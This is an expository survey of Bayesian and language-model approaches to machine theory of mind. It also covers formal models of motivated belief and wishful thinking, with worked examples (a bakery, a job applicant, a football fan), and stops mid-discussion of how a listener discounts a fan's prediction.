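# Objective and motivated belief in machine models of other agents

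## How machines infer what others believe and want

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them, especially beliefs and desires. Psychologists study it in children and adults. Computer scientists try to build it into machines, such as a robot that must work out which cupboard its owner is heading for, or a car that must judge whether a pedestrian has noticed it. The observer is the person or machine that infers the mental states, and the agent is the person or machine that has them. In a narrower, technical sense, a theory of mind is the observer's model of how the agent's beliefs and desires arise and produce action.

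An observer sees only behaviour, and many combinations of beliefs and desires can usually explain the same behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Perhaps he wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. Perhaps he was almost sure it was closed but needed the book so badly that even a small chance of getting it was worth the walk. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and be on his way to the night drop box.

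To choose among these explanations, the observer has to assume something about how the agent's beliefs and desires are related. Most machine models assume objective belief, meaning that the agent's beliefs depend on its evidence, regardless of what it hopes is true. The alternative is motivated belief, in which the agent's hopes also influence its beliefs.

### From evidence to action

In these models, a belief is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent assigns to a state of the world. A desire is a utility, a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. In the forward model, evidence produces belief, and belief and desire together produce action.

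Ana is choosing where to have lunch. The canteen next door is certainly open, and eating there is worth 4 to her. The bakery is a longer walk away and may be closed, in which case she gets no food. A colleague watching her does not know whether she is confident that the bakery is open (probability 0.9) or doubtful (0.3), or whether she is keen on its food (worth 10) or lukewarm (worth 5). The expected utility of the bakery is the probability that it is open times the value of the food, minus 1 for the walk. If Ana is confident and keen, that is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, twice the value of the canteen.

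An agent that strictly maximised expected utility would take the better option every time. Real agents are less tidy, so most models use the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann-rational choice:

$$P(a \mid b, d) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, U(a'))}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, given belief $b$ and desire $d$. Each action has a weight that grows exponentially with its expected utility, and the probability that the agent picks it is its share of the total weight. β sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher expected utility. The agent picks at random when β = 0 and almost never takes a worse action when β is very high.

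### Running the model backwards

Ana walks to the bakery. Her colleague can now turn the forward model round with Bayes' rule:

$$P(b, d \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, d)\, P(b, d)$$

The probability of a combination of belief and desire after seeing the action is proportional to how probable the combination was beforehand, multiplied by how likely it made the action. Suppose the colleague starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25% and sets β to 1.

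| Ana's state of mind | Expected utility of the bakery | Chance that she goes there | Probability once she has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and keen | 8 | 98% | 65% |
| Confident and lukewarm | 3.5 | 38% | 25% |
| Doubtful and keen | 2 | 12% | 8% |
| Doubtful and lukewarm | 0.5 | 3% | 2% |

One short walk has made the colleague 90% sure that Ana was confident and 73% sure that she is keen, up from 50% each.

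The colleague initially treated Ana's belief and desire as unrelated, but her trip links them in his reasoning. If he later learns that she was doubtful about the opening hours, his estimate that she is keen should rise to 80%, because only a strong desire would make the trip worthwhile. If he learns that she was confident, it should fall to 72%, because her confidence already helps explain the trip. This link is not evidence that Ana's desire influenced her belief about the opening hours.

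### Longer plans, and rewards that nobody wrote down

Lunch was a single choice. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the usual tool is the Markov decision process, which has four ingredients: a set of states $s$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s, a)$ for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The value of an action counts its immediate reward plus the best that can follow:

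$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Replacing $U$ with $Q$ in the softmax rule gives a model of an agent that plans ahead, but imperfectly.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behaviour and works back to the reward. In its Bayesian form:

$$P(R \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \propto P(R) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

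The observer supposes a reward function, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, and calculates how probable each observed action would be. It repeats this for each candidate and ranks highest the reward functions that make the whole sequence of actions most probable.

In a plain Markov decision process the agent always knows which state it is in. That leaves the observer with few excuses for odd behaviour: if someone walks to a closed bakery, either the softmax noise did it or they like closed bakeries. A partially observable Markov decision process removes the restriction. The agent now receives observations that may leave the state uncertain, and it keeps a belief that it revises as it goes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum write the revision as

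$$b_t(y) \propto P(o_t \mid x_t, y)\, b_{t-1}(y)$$

where $y$ is a possible state of the surroundings, $x_t$ is where the agent stands and $o_t$ is what it sees from there. The new belief in $y$ is the old belief, scaled by how well $y$ predicts what the agent has just seen. Nothing in the formula refers to what the agent wants.

An intermediate design gives the agent full information but withholds some of it from the observer. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a player searching for a gem in a maze with locked doors. Only the player knew which boxes held the keys. If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, the player probably believes that it doesn't contain one. Estimates from the paper's model correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements of the player's goal and at 0.92 with their ratings of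 sentences about the player's beliefs.

### The food-truck experiments

The standard example of inferring belief and desire together comes from *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). In the first experiment, people watched short animations of a hungry student on a campus with three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The campus had two parking spots for them, so at most two trucks could come on any day. In the most telling animation, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck.

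People who saw this judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The model can produce the same answer because only a student who wants Mexican food and thinks the truck has a fair chance of being round the corner has a good reason to walk the whole route. A simpler rule, such as "people want what they walk towards", cannot produce it, because the Mexican truck never appears on the screen.

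Sixteen participants rated the student's desire for each truck and his initial belief about the far spot, on seven-point scales. Across 73 scenarios the model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Baker and colleagues then broke the model on purpose to see which parts mattered:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
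|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Statistical cues from motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row is the most relevant to inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the state of the world infers beliefs very poorly, as expected, but is also clearly worse at inferring desires, because the mistaken assumption about belief distorts the estimate of what the agent wants.

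In the last row, a crude rule based on which way the student moved, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, predicted the belief judgements as well as the full model did. But its predictions fell into two clusters, and it predicted the desire judgements worse than any other model. The case for the full model therefore depends on its ability to predict both kinds of judgement.

A second experiment, with 176 participants, asked people to infer where the food carts were from the agent's behaviour. This time the experimenters told people what the agent preferred (Afghani food over Burmese, and both over Colombian) and hid the carts from them. The Afghani and Burmese carts might also be closed. On one path the agent looks into the north hall, goes on to the west hall, then comes back and eats in the north. Most people worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west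 and the Colombian in the east. The agent had found his favourite cart closed and gone back to his second choice. Over 19 such paths the correlation between the model's inferences and people's was 0.91, against 0.63 or less for each of the three alternatives.

These fits are impressive, but they cover only behaviour that can be explained as rational. The first experiment was designed with 78 scenarios, and the analysis leaves out five in which the student's path made no sense for any rational agent. When Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum reported on the same design in 2011, they kept such trials in, and those trials accounted for most of the largest mismatches.

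The models were also measured against people's judgments. A triangle on a screen has no beliefs for a model to get right or wrong, so the experiments test how people infer mental states and do not settle how minds work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may attribute more rationality to others than those others have.

### Unrelated until the agent moves

None of the alternative models in those experiments let the student's desire for Mexican food raise his confidence that the Mexican truck had come. The full model rules this out in two places. Its belief update uses evidence and earlier belief, but not utility. Its prior, the observer's starting assumption, is a joint distribution over beliefs and desires, which could in principle connect the two, but Baker and colleagues fill it from approximately uniform grids. Every pairing of a belief with a desire starts out about equally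 probable, so knowing what the student wants gives the observer no information about what he believes until he takes a step.

Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017), in *So Good It Has to Be True*, single this out as a fundamental assumption of the whole family of models, and call any model that makes it a rational theory of mind. It comes from standard decision theory, in which a rational agent keeps belief and desire apart. It is convenient as well, since the modeller can specify two small priors in place of one large one. But it is an assumption about people, and a fit to judgements cannot vindicate it when no competing model drops it. (Whether choices could ever settle the matter is a harder problem.)

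A prior that links desire and belief does affect the answers. In the example of Ana, her colleague's prior could instead give 35% to confident and keen, 35% to doubtful and lukewarm, and 15% to each of the mixed cases, so that keenness and confidence tend to go together. With nothing else changed, he would be 84% sure that she is keen after the same walk to the bakery, compared with 73% in the original example. Such a prior need not reflect wishful thinking, since regular customers of a bakery tend to know when it is open.

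### How researchers build these models in 2026

According to the review in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026), explicit Bayesian models like the food-truck model are still the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about other minds. They represent belief and desire as separate, labelled variables, so anyone can see the assumptions and change them. However, somebody has to specify the states, utilities and likelihoods by hand.

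Newer systems give much of that work to a language model. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a story, proposes the relevant mental variables with a few candidate values for each, and estimates the conditional probabilities. The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each candidate value is. It averaged 81% correct on five benchmarks, against 63% for GPT-4o answering unaided, though both figures date from an earlier generation of language models. *AutoToM* still treats belief and goal as independent in the prior, since its inference formula for a partially observable setting multiplies a probability for the belief by a separate probability for the goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot system that does inverse planning largely by prompting a language model. The model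 predicts what the human partner would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the partner did.

Another approach is to train a neural network on many recorded paths so that it learns to make predictions from observed behaviour. The best-known example is ToMnet (2018). Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that such networks need no hand-built model of the agent, but their internal representations are opaque, and nobody can directly change "the belief". Their own network has separate outputs for belief and desire, so a user can make the modelled agent believe a café is closed and see how the predicted destination changes. They trained it on simulated pedestrians whose preferences and beliefs interact only in the choice of destination, so the independence of belief and desire comes from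 the training data.

Finally, one can describe a situation to a language model and ask what the person in it thinks or wants. Language models can pass false-belief tasks, which test the ability to recognize that someone else holds a belief one knows is wrong, but *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) notes gaps on some other tasks. Nobody writes down a prior with this method. The model learned any connection it makes between wanting and believing during training, and an experimenter can find that connection only by asking well-chosen questions.

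*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model reasons consistently about what others believe and want. It uses two puzzles with the same logical structure, one about fruit in a nearby box or a distant basket, the other about films starting in 5 or 90 minutes. A model with a single coherent theory of mind should give matching answers to both. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the puzzles, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about desires barely matched, at 0.18. When it had to infer both together, the correlation was 0.39. Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024 on a model that several generations have since replaced, so the results are no guide to current systems, though the same method can be used to test them.

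## Objective and motivated belief defined

To separate motivated belief from cases like that of the bakery's well-informed regular customers, let $b$ be the agent's belief, $e$ all the evidence she has, and $d$ her desire. Her belief is objective if

$$P(b \mid e, d) = P(b \mid e)$$

A belief is objective if an observer who already knows the agent's evidence learns nothing more about the belief by finding out what she hopes for. Keen customers are more confident than others only because they have seen the opening hours more often, so the link between keenness and confidence disappears once the observer accounts for this. An objective belief can still be false. The evidence may mislead the agent, or she may reason badly, provided she would reason just as badly whatever she wanted.

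A belief is motivated if the equality fails because the desire acts directly on the belief. The word "directly" is needed because the equality can also fail for other reasons. The cleanest test is to imagine changing only the desire, with the evidence held fixed, and check whether the belief changes. Suppose Ana loses her appetite for pastry on the way to work, learns nothing new about the bakery, and becomes less sure that it is open. Her earlier confidence was then at least partly motivated.

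Motivated belief is wishful thinking when it is biased towards what the agent wants. It can also be biased the other way, as with a traveller who is most certain of missing the train he most needs to catch. The motive may be the pleasure of looking forward to something good, but *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) lists several others, including the wish to keep oneself working, to belong to a group, or to keep believing that the world is just.

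### Cases that look alike

Someone who has bet on a horse usually both expects and wants it to win. Her expectation led her to bet, and the bet gave her a reason to care, so the match between her belief and desire is not evidence of wishful thinking. Seeing someone act also leads an observer to connect that person's beliefs and desires, as Ana's walk did for her colleague. Among people who all paid the same price to enter a lottery, those who care least about the prize were probably the most confident of winning. Strong desire therefore goes with weak belief in this group, which is the reverse of wishful thinking.

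Detecting wishful thinking among gamblers requires comparing their beliefs before and after they acquire a stake. Mayraz's *Priors and Desires* (2011) and Caplin and Leahy's *Wishful Thinking* (2019) both cite a 1968 study in which Knox and Inkster interviewed people at a racetrack. Those who had just placed their bets were more confident in their horse than those still queuing to bet. Both groups had already picked a horse, so picking one does not explain the difference. A later experiment that Caplin and Leahy describe comes closer to this test. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec paid people for accurate predictions, then gave them a stake in the outcome and asked again. People tended to reverse their predictions when the outcome they had thought less likely became the one that paid.

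Desire can also determine which evidence a person has. A man who fears a hereditary illness declines the genetic test and goes on thinking his chances are even. His belief is objective because it fits the evidence he has, even though fear kept him from getting more. Choosing which evidence to examine cannot make a careful reasoner more hopeful on average, because her belief beforehand must equal the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability. If she knows she is reading only favourable reviews, she will discount the praise. Her belief is motivated if she forgets to do so because she likes the conclusion.

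Arfini and Magnani (2021), in *Embodied Irrationality?*, similarly distinguish avoiding a particular piece of information, knowing what it is and why one would rather not have it, from avoiding every situation in which one might learn something unwelcome. On their account, wishful thinking requires a person to be unaware that his hopes are affecting his judgement, so the man who declines the test is not thinking wishfully if he knows what he is doing. But they count discarding unwelcome information as part of wishful thinking, whereas under the equality above it is a fact about the evidence. An observer who cannot see what the agent has read will find the two hard to tell apart.

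A football referee who supports the home side may be confident that it will win because he intends to award it a penalty. If he switched allegiance, his prediction would switch too. Yet a neutral person who knew his intentions would make the same prediction, so his wish is evidence about what he will do. The evidence $e$ must therefore include what the agent knows about his own plans and powers. It is simpler to test beliefs about things the agent cannot influence.

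General optimism differs from motivated belief. Some people overestimate the chance that any shop is open, any train is on time or any patient will recover, even when they do not care about the outcome. Their estimates would not change if their desires did. An observer who meets them only when they want something could easily mistake them for wishful thinkers.

A seller who wants to get rid of a car may say that the engine is sound, even if his desire to sell has not affected what he believes. The definition concerns belief, so a lie does not count as motivated belief, however strongly desire shapes it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had reason to pay for accuracy, because people are more likely to report a belief honestly when misreporting it loses them money.

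Finally, a desire can adapt to a belief. An applicant who hears that a university is almost certain to reject him may stop wanting to go there. Across many applicants, desire and confidence are then correlated and the equality fails, but this is because the belief affects the desire. If he recovered his enthusiasm without hearing any news, his estimate of his chances would not change. People call this sour grapes, but the fox in Aesop's fable changes his belief about the grapes. He decides that the ones he cannot reach are sour because this spares him disappointment, so his belief is motivated.

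### A prior that leans towards the desired outcome

Four formal models describe how a desire might shift a belief, and one example can illustrate them all. Tom has interviewed for a job and can no longer affect the result. Someone with the same evidence but no stake in the outcome would put his chance of getting the job at 30%. This is the objective belief, $p$, and Tom's actual belief is $q$.

In the simplest model, Tom starts from a prior that leans towards getting the job, say 60%, and updates correctly on all later evidence. A week passes without a call, which is four times as likely if the company has rejected him. The neutral person's estimate falls from 30% to 10%, and Tom's from 60% to 27%. After two more independent pieces of equally bad news, the estimates are 0.7% and 2.3%. Such evidence shrinks the bias unless Tom started out certain.

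In this model, Tom's desire shapes his initial belief, before any news arrives. If another company hires him and he stops caring about the first job, his belief about it doesn't change.

### The exponential tilt

In the second model, desire reweights the objective belief:

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)\, e^{\omega u(s)}}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\, e^{\omega u(s')}}$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $u(s)$ is how much the agent values being in it, and ω is the coupling strength. The numerator raises the weight of states the agent likes and lowers the weight of those he dislikes. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. When ω is zero the belief is objective, and when it is negative the agent is a pessimist.

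Suppose that getting the job is worth +1 to Tom, not getting it is worth −1, and ω is 0.5. Then

$$q = \frac{0.30\, e^{0.5}}{0.30\, e^{0.5} + 0.70\, e^{-0.5}} = \frac{0.495}{0.495 + 0.425} \approx 0.54$$

Tom now thinks he is more likely than not to get a job that he will probably not get. The effect is easier to see with odds. For any two states $A$ and $B$,

$$\ln \frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \ln \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \omega\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

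The last term is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for Tom, which multiplies his odds by about 2.72. Mayraz points out that evidence enters Bayes' rule in the same way, so Tom's wish has the same effect as news that is about 2.72 times as likely if he has the job as if he doesn't. It is as though he thought the result had been arranged in his favor.

Evidence and desire both add to the log-odds, so their order makes no difference. As long as Tom's desire stays constant, a tilted belief is therefore the same as one that began with a suitably biased prior. The two models differ when his desire changes, because the tilt changes with it and disappears as soon as he stops caring. This is why Mayraz can explain bettors who become more confident in a horse when they bet on it, without learning anything new about it.

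The tilt changes belief most when the evidence is unclear. With the same utilities and the same ω, it raises an objective chance of 1% to 2.7% and one of 99% to 99.6%. An impossible outcome remains impossible. Caplin and Leahy note that the gap between $q$ and $p$ is widest when the good outcome is somewhat less likely than the bad one. For Tom, the gap is widest at an objective chance of 38%, which the tilt would raise to 62%.

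Wishful thinkers of this kind can also appear to reason from irrelevant news. Mayraz imagines a manager working on a merger that may succeed or fail, and that may or may not matter for her promotion. Objectively, the merger's success and its relevance to her promotion are independent, and each has a probability of 1/2. If the merger matters, she gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Otherwise she is unaffected. With ω set to ln 2, she gives success a probability of 2/3. When she learns that the merger does matter, she raises this to 4/5, although the news has no bearing on whether it will succeed. An observer who assumed that her beliefs were objective would conclude that she knew of some connection between the merger's success and its relevance to her promotion.

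Mayraz reaches the exponential form from four assumptions about how beliefs respond to payoffs:

- Desire cannot make an impossible event possible, or a possible one impossible.
- Changing the payoff in one event leaves the relative probabilities of the other events alone.
- Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing.
- Small changes in payoffs produce small changes in belief.

If at least three distinct events are possible, no other formula satisfies all four conditions. The result does not determine ω, which must be measured relative to a scale of utility, since doubling every utility and halving ω gives the same beliefs. Anyone applying the formula must also decide which uncertainties are open to distortion. A man who readily talks himself into optimism about his job prospects may be unable to do the same about a coin he knows to be fair.

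### Deriving the tilt from a trade-off

Caplin and Leahy arrive at the same formula by supposing that people enjoy looking forward to good things, but find it harder to hold a belief the further it strays from the evidence. The agent's belief is the $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_s q(s)\,u(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{\omega} \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The sum on the left is expected utility, calculated with the agent's own belief $q$. It measures how good the future looks to him, and if he maximized it alone, he would be certain of the best outcome. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if $q$ gives any weight to a state that $p$ rules out. Caplin and Leahy connect it to how easily experience would expose the distortion. The factor 1/ω is the penalty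 per unit of divergence, so a large ω makes the penalty for self-deception small.

The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(s)$ to zero gives

$$u(s) - \frac{1}{\omega}\left(\ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$\ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)} = \omega\,u(s) - 1 - \omega\lambda$$

The last two terms are the same for every state. Taking exponentials turns them into a constant, so $q(s)$ is proportional to $p(s)\,e^{\omega u(s)}$, and dividing by the total gives the tilt. For positive ω the quantity has a single peak, so this is the maximum. Tom's figures show the balance:

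| Tom's belief that he got the job | How good the future looks | Cost of distortion | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.59 | −0.79 |

The model does not assume that Tom does this sum. Caplin and Leahy do not model the mental process involved, which might be selective memory or selective attention. The exponential shape depends on the choice of cost function. Augias and Barreto use the same objective because it is easy to work with, and show that their main results hold for a wider family of cost functions. They also note that the bias reverses, making the agent too cautious, if he guards against the worst plausible belief instead of enjoying the best one.

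In Caplin and Leahy's variant, the agent misreads each new signal by exaggerating how likely it would be in the state he hopes for, then applies Bayes' rule correctly to that misreading. Two people with different priors can read the same report this way and end up further apart. These beliefs are motivated too, because what people want changes how they read the report but not the report itself.

### Beliefs that trade pleasure against bad decisions

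In Caplin and Leahy's model, distorting a belief is costly in itself. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, locate the cost in the decisions that a false belief leads to. If the agent anticipates an outcome in one period and experiences it in the next, the chosen belief maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E_q[u(a_q)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_p[u(a_q)]$$

where $a_q$ is the action that looks best to someone who believes $q$. The left half is the pleasure of anticipation, which depends on what the agent believes. The right half is what he can really expect, which depends on the objective probabilities and on an action chosen with the wrong ones in mind. Brunnermeier and Parker regard the process that strikes this balance as unconscious, so the agent does not know that his beliefs are biased.

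They find that a little optimism usually does more good than harm. In a simplified version of Tom's case, he must decide how many other applications to drop. If his true chance is $p$ but he believes it is $q$, his worse decision lowers his welfare by $c(q-p)^2$. Raising his belief above $p$ also adds $2(q-p)$ to his pleasure in looking ahead. If $p$ is 0.30 and $c$ is 4, raising his belief to 0.31 adds 0.02 in pleasure and does only 0.0004 in harm, because a small change to the best decision makes it only slightly worse. His net gain is largest at $q = p + 1/c$, which is 0.55. If $c$ were 20, this would be 0.35. If $c$ were 1, the formula would give a value above 1, so he would be certain of success.

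Brunnermeier and Parker also show that the same desire and the same evidence need not produce the same belief. In one of their examples, identical investors trade an asset whose good outcome has an objective probability of 75%. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors believe the probability is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against the asset. Each group enjoys looking forward to its own winnings, and nobody holds the objective belief. An observer who knew all the investors' tastes and information still could not tell which belief a particular investor held.

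### A constraint in logic

Lorini's *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) describes agents who rank possible worlds separately by plausibility and by desirability, without numerical probabilities. An agent believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds she ranks as most plausible. She strongly desires it if she prefers every world in which it is true to every world in which it is false. The two rankings are independent by default because the logic describes ideally rational agents.

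To describe a wishful thinker, Lorini requires that her most plausible worlds be either all among the most desirable or all among the least desirable. It follows that

$$(SD\,\varphi \wedge \neg B\,\neg\varphi) \rightarrow B\,\varphi$$

If she strongly desires φ and does not believe that φ is false, she believes φ. Since she does not believe that φ is false, it is true in at least one of her most plausible worlds. The constraint makes those worlds equally desirable, and if she strongly desires φ, it has the same truth value in all equally desirable worlds. So φ is true in all her most plausible worlds.

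Lorini leaves a full analysis for later work, and the constraint has some odd consequences. Suppose the company might offer Tom a senior post, a junior post or nothing, and the evidence clearly favours the junior post. Under the constraint, he cannot believe he will get the junior post, because that outcome is neither his best nor his worst, though the formula alone would allow the belief. But a pessimist who believes the worst for no reason satisfies both the formula and the constraint. Lorini describes the wishful thinker as lacking a *reason* to believe the contrary, but the formula only requires that she does not believe it.

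### Whether larger stakes mean larger distortions

The models disagree about stakes, partly because the word can refer either to how much the agent wants an outcome or to how much a mistaken belief would cost him. The biased-prior model makes no prediction until someone specifies how the prior depends on the desire. The other three do:

| Change in Tom's situation | Tilt, as Mayraz uses it | Brunnermeier and Parker | Lorini |
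|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the job more | More bias | More bias | No effect |
| Misjudging his chances costs more | No effect | Less bias | No effect |
| Every gain and loss grows tenfold | Much more bias | No effect | No effect |

The last row shows the sharpest contrast. Multiplying Tom's utilities by ten, with ω unchanged, raises his tilted belief from 54% to more than 99.9%. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the pleasure of a tilted belief and the loss from acting on it grow in proportion, so the best compromise stays the same. Lorini's agent only ranks outcomes, and multiplying the utilities doesn't change the ranking.

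Mayraz applies the tilt to criminal punishment. If a burglar has an objective 30% chance of being caught, faces a sentence that would lower his payoff by 1, and has ω equal to 1, he puts the chance at 14%, so his expected punishment is 0.14. If the sentence doubles, he has more reason to hope that he will escape and puts the chance at 5.5%. His expected punishment then falls to 0.11, so the harsher sentence deters him less. Better policing would raise the objective probability and so deter him more, whatever the value of ω.

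Mayraz uses the same formula as Caplin and Leahy but puts different utilities into it. Mayraz uses the interests a person already has before the choice. Caplin and Leahy use the utilities of whichever option the person is considering, which makes uncertain options more attractive. In one of their examples, doing a task today has a utility of −1. Putting it off has a utility of −0.5 if tomorrow is free and −2 if it is busy, with equal chances, so delay averages −1.25. With ω at 1, someone considering delay thinks tomorrow is 82% likely to be free, expects a utility of −0.77, and puts the task off. On Mayraz's account, a person who had no stake in tomorrow's schedule before the choice arose would do the task today. Caplin and Leahy's version also changes the effect of serious mistakes. The worse an action's bad outcome would be, the more reason the agent has to believe that it will not happen.

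The evidence these economists cite is mixed. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers are very accurate, and that people in experiments are most optimistic when nothing depends on their answers. But a forecaster usually has no reason to hope for rain, so her accuracy is also compatible with the tilt. Mayraz cites Hoffman's research on truck drivers who overestimated their productivity, and hence their pay, and stayed in jobs they would have done better to leave. He takes this research and his own experiment on price forecasts as signs that the bias does not shrink when errors are costly. Augias and Barreto also cite an experiment by Coutts (2019) that favours an account based on the psychological cost of distortion over one based on the cost of bad decisions.

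## What people assume about one another's beliefs

People may assume that hope distorts the beliefs of others, whether or not it does. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman tested for this assumption in two experiments published in 2015 and two revised ones in 2017. The answer matters for machine observers because researchers usually judge them, as they judged the food-truck model, by how well their inferences match people's.

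The experiments compare the rational theory of mind with an optimistic one, in which desire influences belief directly.

### Two models of a football fan

In 2015 Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman illustrated both models with a fan judging his team. Let θ be the team's skill, meaning its chance of winning any one match. The fan has seen $n$ matches, and his team won $e$ of them. In the rational model he uses Bayes' rule to decide how plausible each value of θ is:

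$$p(\theta \mid e) \propto p(e \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The term $p(e \mid \theta)$ is the chance that a team of skill θ wins exactly $e$ matches out of $n$, treating each match as the toss of a weighted coin. The optimistic model changes only the prior:

$$p(\theta \mid e, d) \propto p(e \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid d)$$

Here $d$ is the fan's desire. If he wants the team to win, his prior favours high values of θ. Tom had the same biased prior in the simplest model of his job application, but here an observer attributes it to someone else. An observer using the rational model expects a supporter and an opponent who have seen the same matches to hold the same belief, while one using the optimistic model expects the supporter to be more confident.

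### What people thought Josh believed

To find out which model people use, the experimenters had to give someone a desire without revealing his beliefs. If he chose his own bet, even an observer with a rational theory of mind would infer that he thought he would win, so the 2017 experiment used a spinning wheel to set the stakes.

Forty people watched a stick figure called Josh play a game with a Galton board, a vertical board on which a marble bounces off pegs and lands in one of two bins. They first saw two practice drops from the centre, one into each bin. In four baseline trials, they saw where the marble would start and estimated how likely Josh thought it was to land in a particular bin. A wheel then determined whether Josh would win or lose $1 if the marble landed in one of the bins, with nothing at stake in the other. Participants judged his beliefs for both stakes at each of the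 four starting positions. After the practice drops, they never saw where the marble landed.

Another 40 people played the game themselves. They began with a $1 bonus and knew that one randomly chosen trial could add a dollar to it or take it away. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman estimated how far each stake moved people's answers from the baseline:

| Effect on the estimated chance | Josh's belief | Participant's own belief |
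|---|---|---|
| The outcome wins $1 | 0.96 (p = .004) | −0.09 (p = .76) |
| The outcome loses $1 | −0.70 (p = .036) | 0.09 (p = .76) |
| Starting position of the marble | 10.37 (p < .001) | 8.88 (p < .001) |

These coefficients are changes in log-odds, so a positive number means people thought the outcome more likely. People expected Josh to overestimate his chances of winning and of avoiding a loss. People who played the game themselves showed no such shift. In a joint analysis, the stakes affected the two groups differently (β = 0.43, p < .001).

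The 2015 version used a different statistical model that gives a better sense of scale. Participants thought a possible win would raise Josh's estimate by 6.4 percentage points and a possible loss would lower it by 4.7. These shifts are modest, and in both versions the marble's position mattered far more, so participants still expected Josh to take the board into account.

The stakes in 2015 were $5 for one group of participants and either $5 or $50 for another. The larger sum made no difference, and the $1 stakes of 2017 had about the same effect as $5. This is hard to reconcile with an exponential tilt. If $5 raises Josh's estimate of an even chance to 56%, and he values money in proportion to the amount, then $50 would raise it to 93% at the same coupling strength. People seem to have considered which outcome Josh wanted but paid little attention to how much he wanted it. Their judgements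 did resemble the tilt in that the shift in log-odds showed no sign of depending on where the marble started, although 40 people are too few to rule that out.

Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman conclude that people over-attributed wishful thinking in this game, but say they do not know why. Perhaps people think that everyone else is wishful and that only they themselves are clever enough to correct for it. Or perhaps participants assumed that a dollar mattered more to Josh than to themselves. Josh was a drawn character, so the study compared one group's judgments about him with another group's own beliefs.

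The evidence that the players had no bias is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. The standard errors of the players' two coefficients are about 0.3, so the study could easily have missed a real bias half the size of the one people attributed to Josh. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman acknowledge that people may be exaggerating a small but real tendency. They suggest this could explain why studies find wishful thinking more reliably when participants reason about people than when they estimate bare probabilities.

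### What a listener can learn from a fan

If people think that fans are wishful, they should also be careful about what they learn from them. Suppose a listener hasn't seen any matches, and hears a fan predict the result of the next one. Call his prediction $s$. She doesn't know how many wins he saw, so Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman have her consider every possible number:

$$p(s \mid \theta, d) = \sum_e p(s \mid e, d)\, p(e \mid \theta)$$

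The team's skill determines how likely the fan was to see each record. The record and his desire together determine how likely he is to make this prediction. Desire is absent from the last term because wanting the team to win does not change the matches he saw. She then revises her own view of the team:

$$p(\theta \mid s, d) \propto p(s \mid \theta, d)\, p(\theta)$$

In the rational model, $d$ drops out of both equations, so she learns the same thing from any two people who have seen the same number of matches and make the same prediction.

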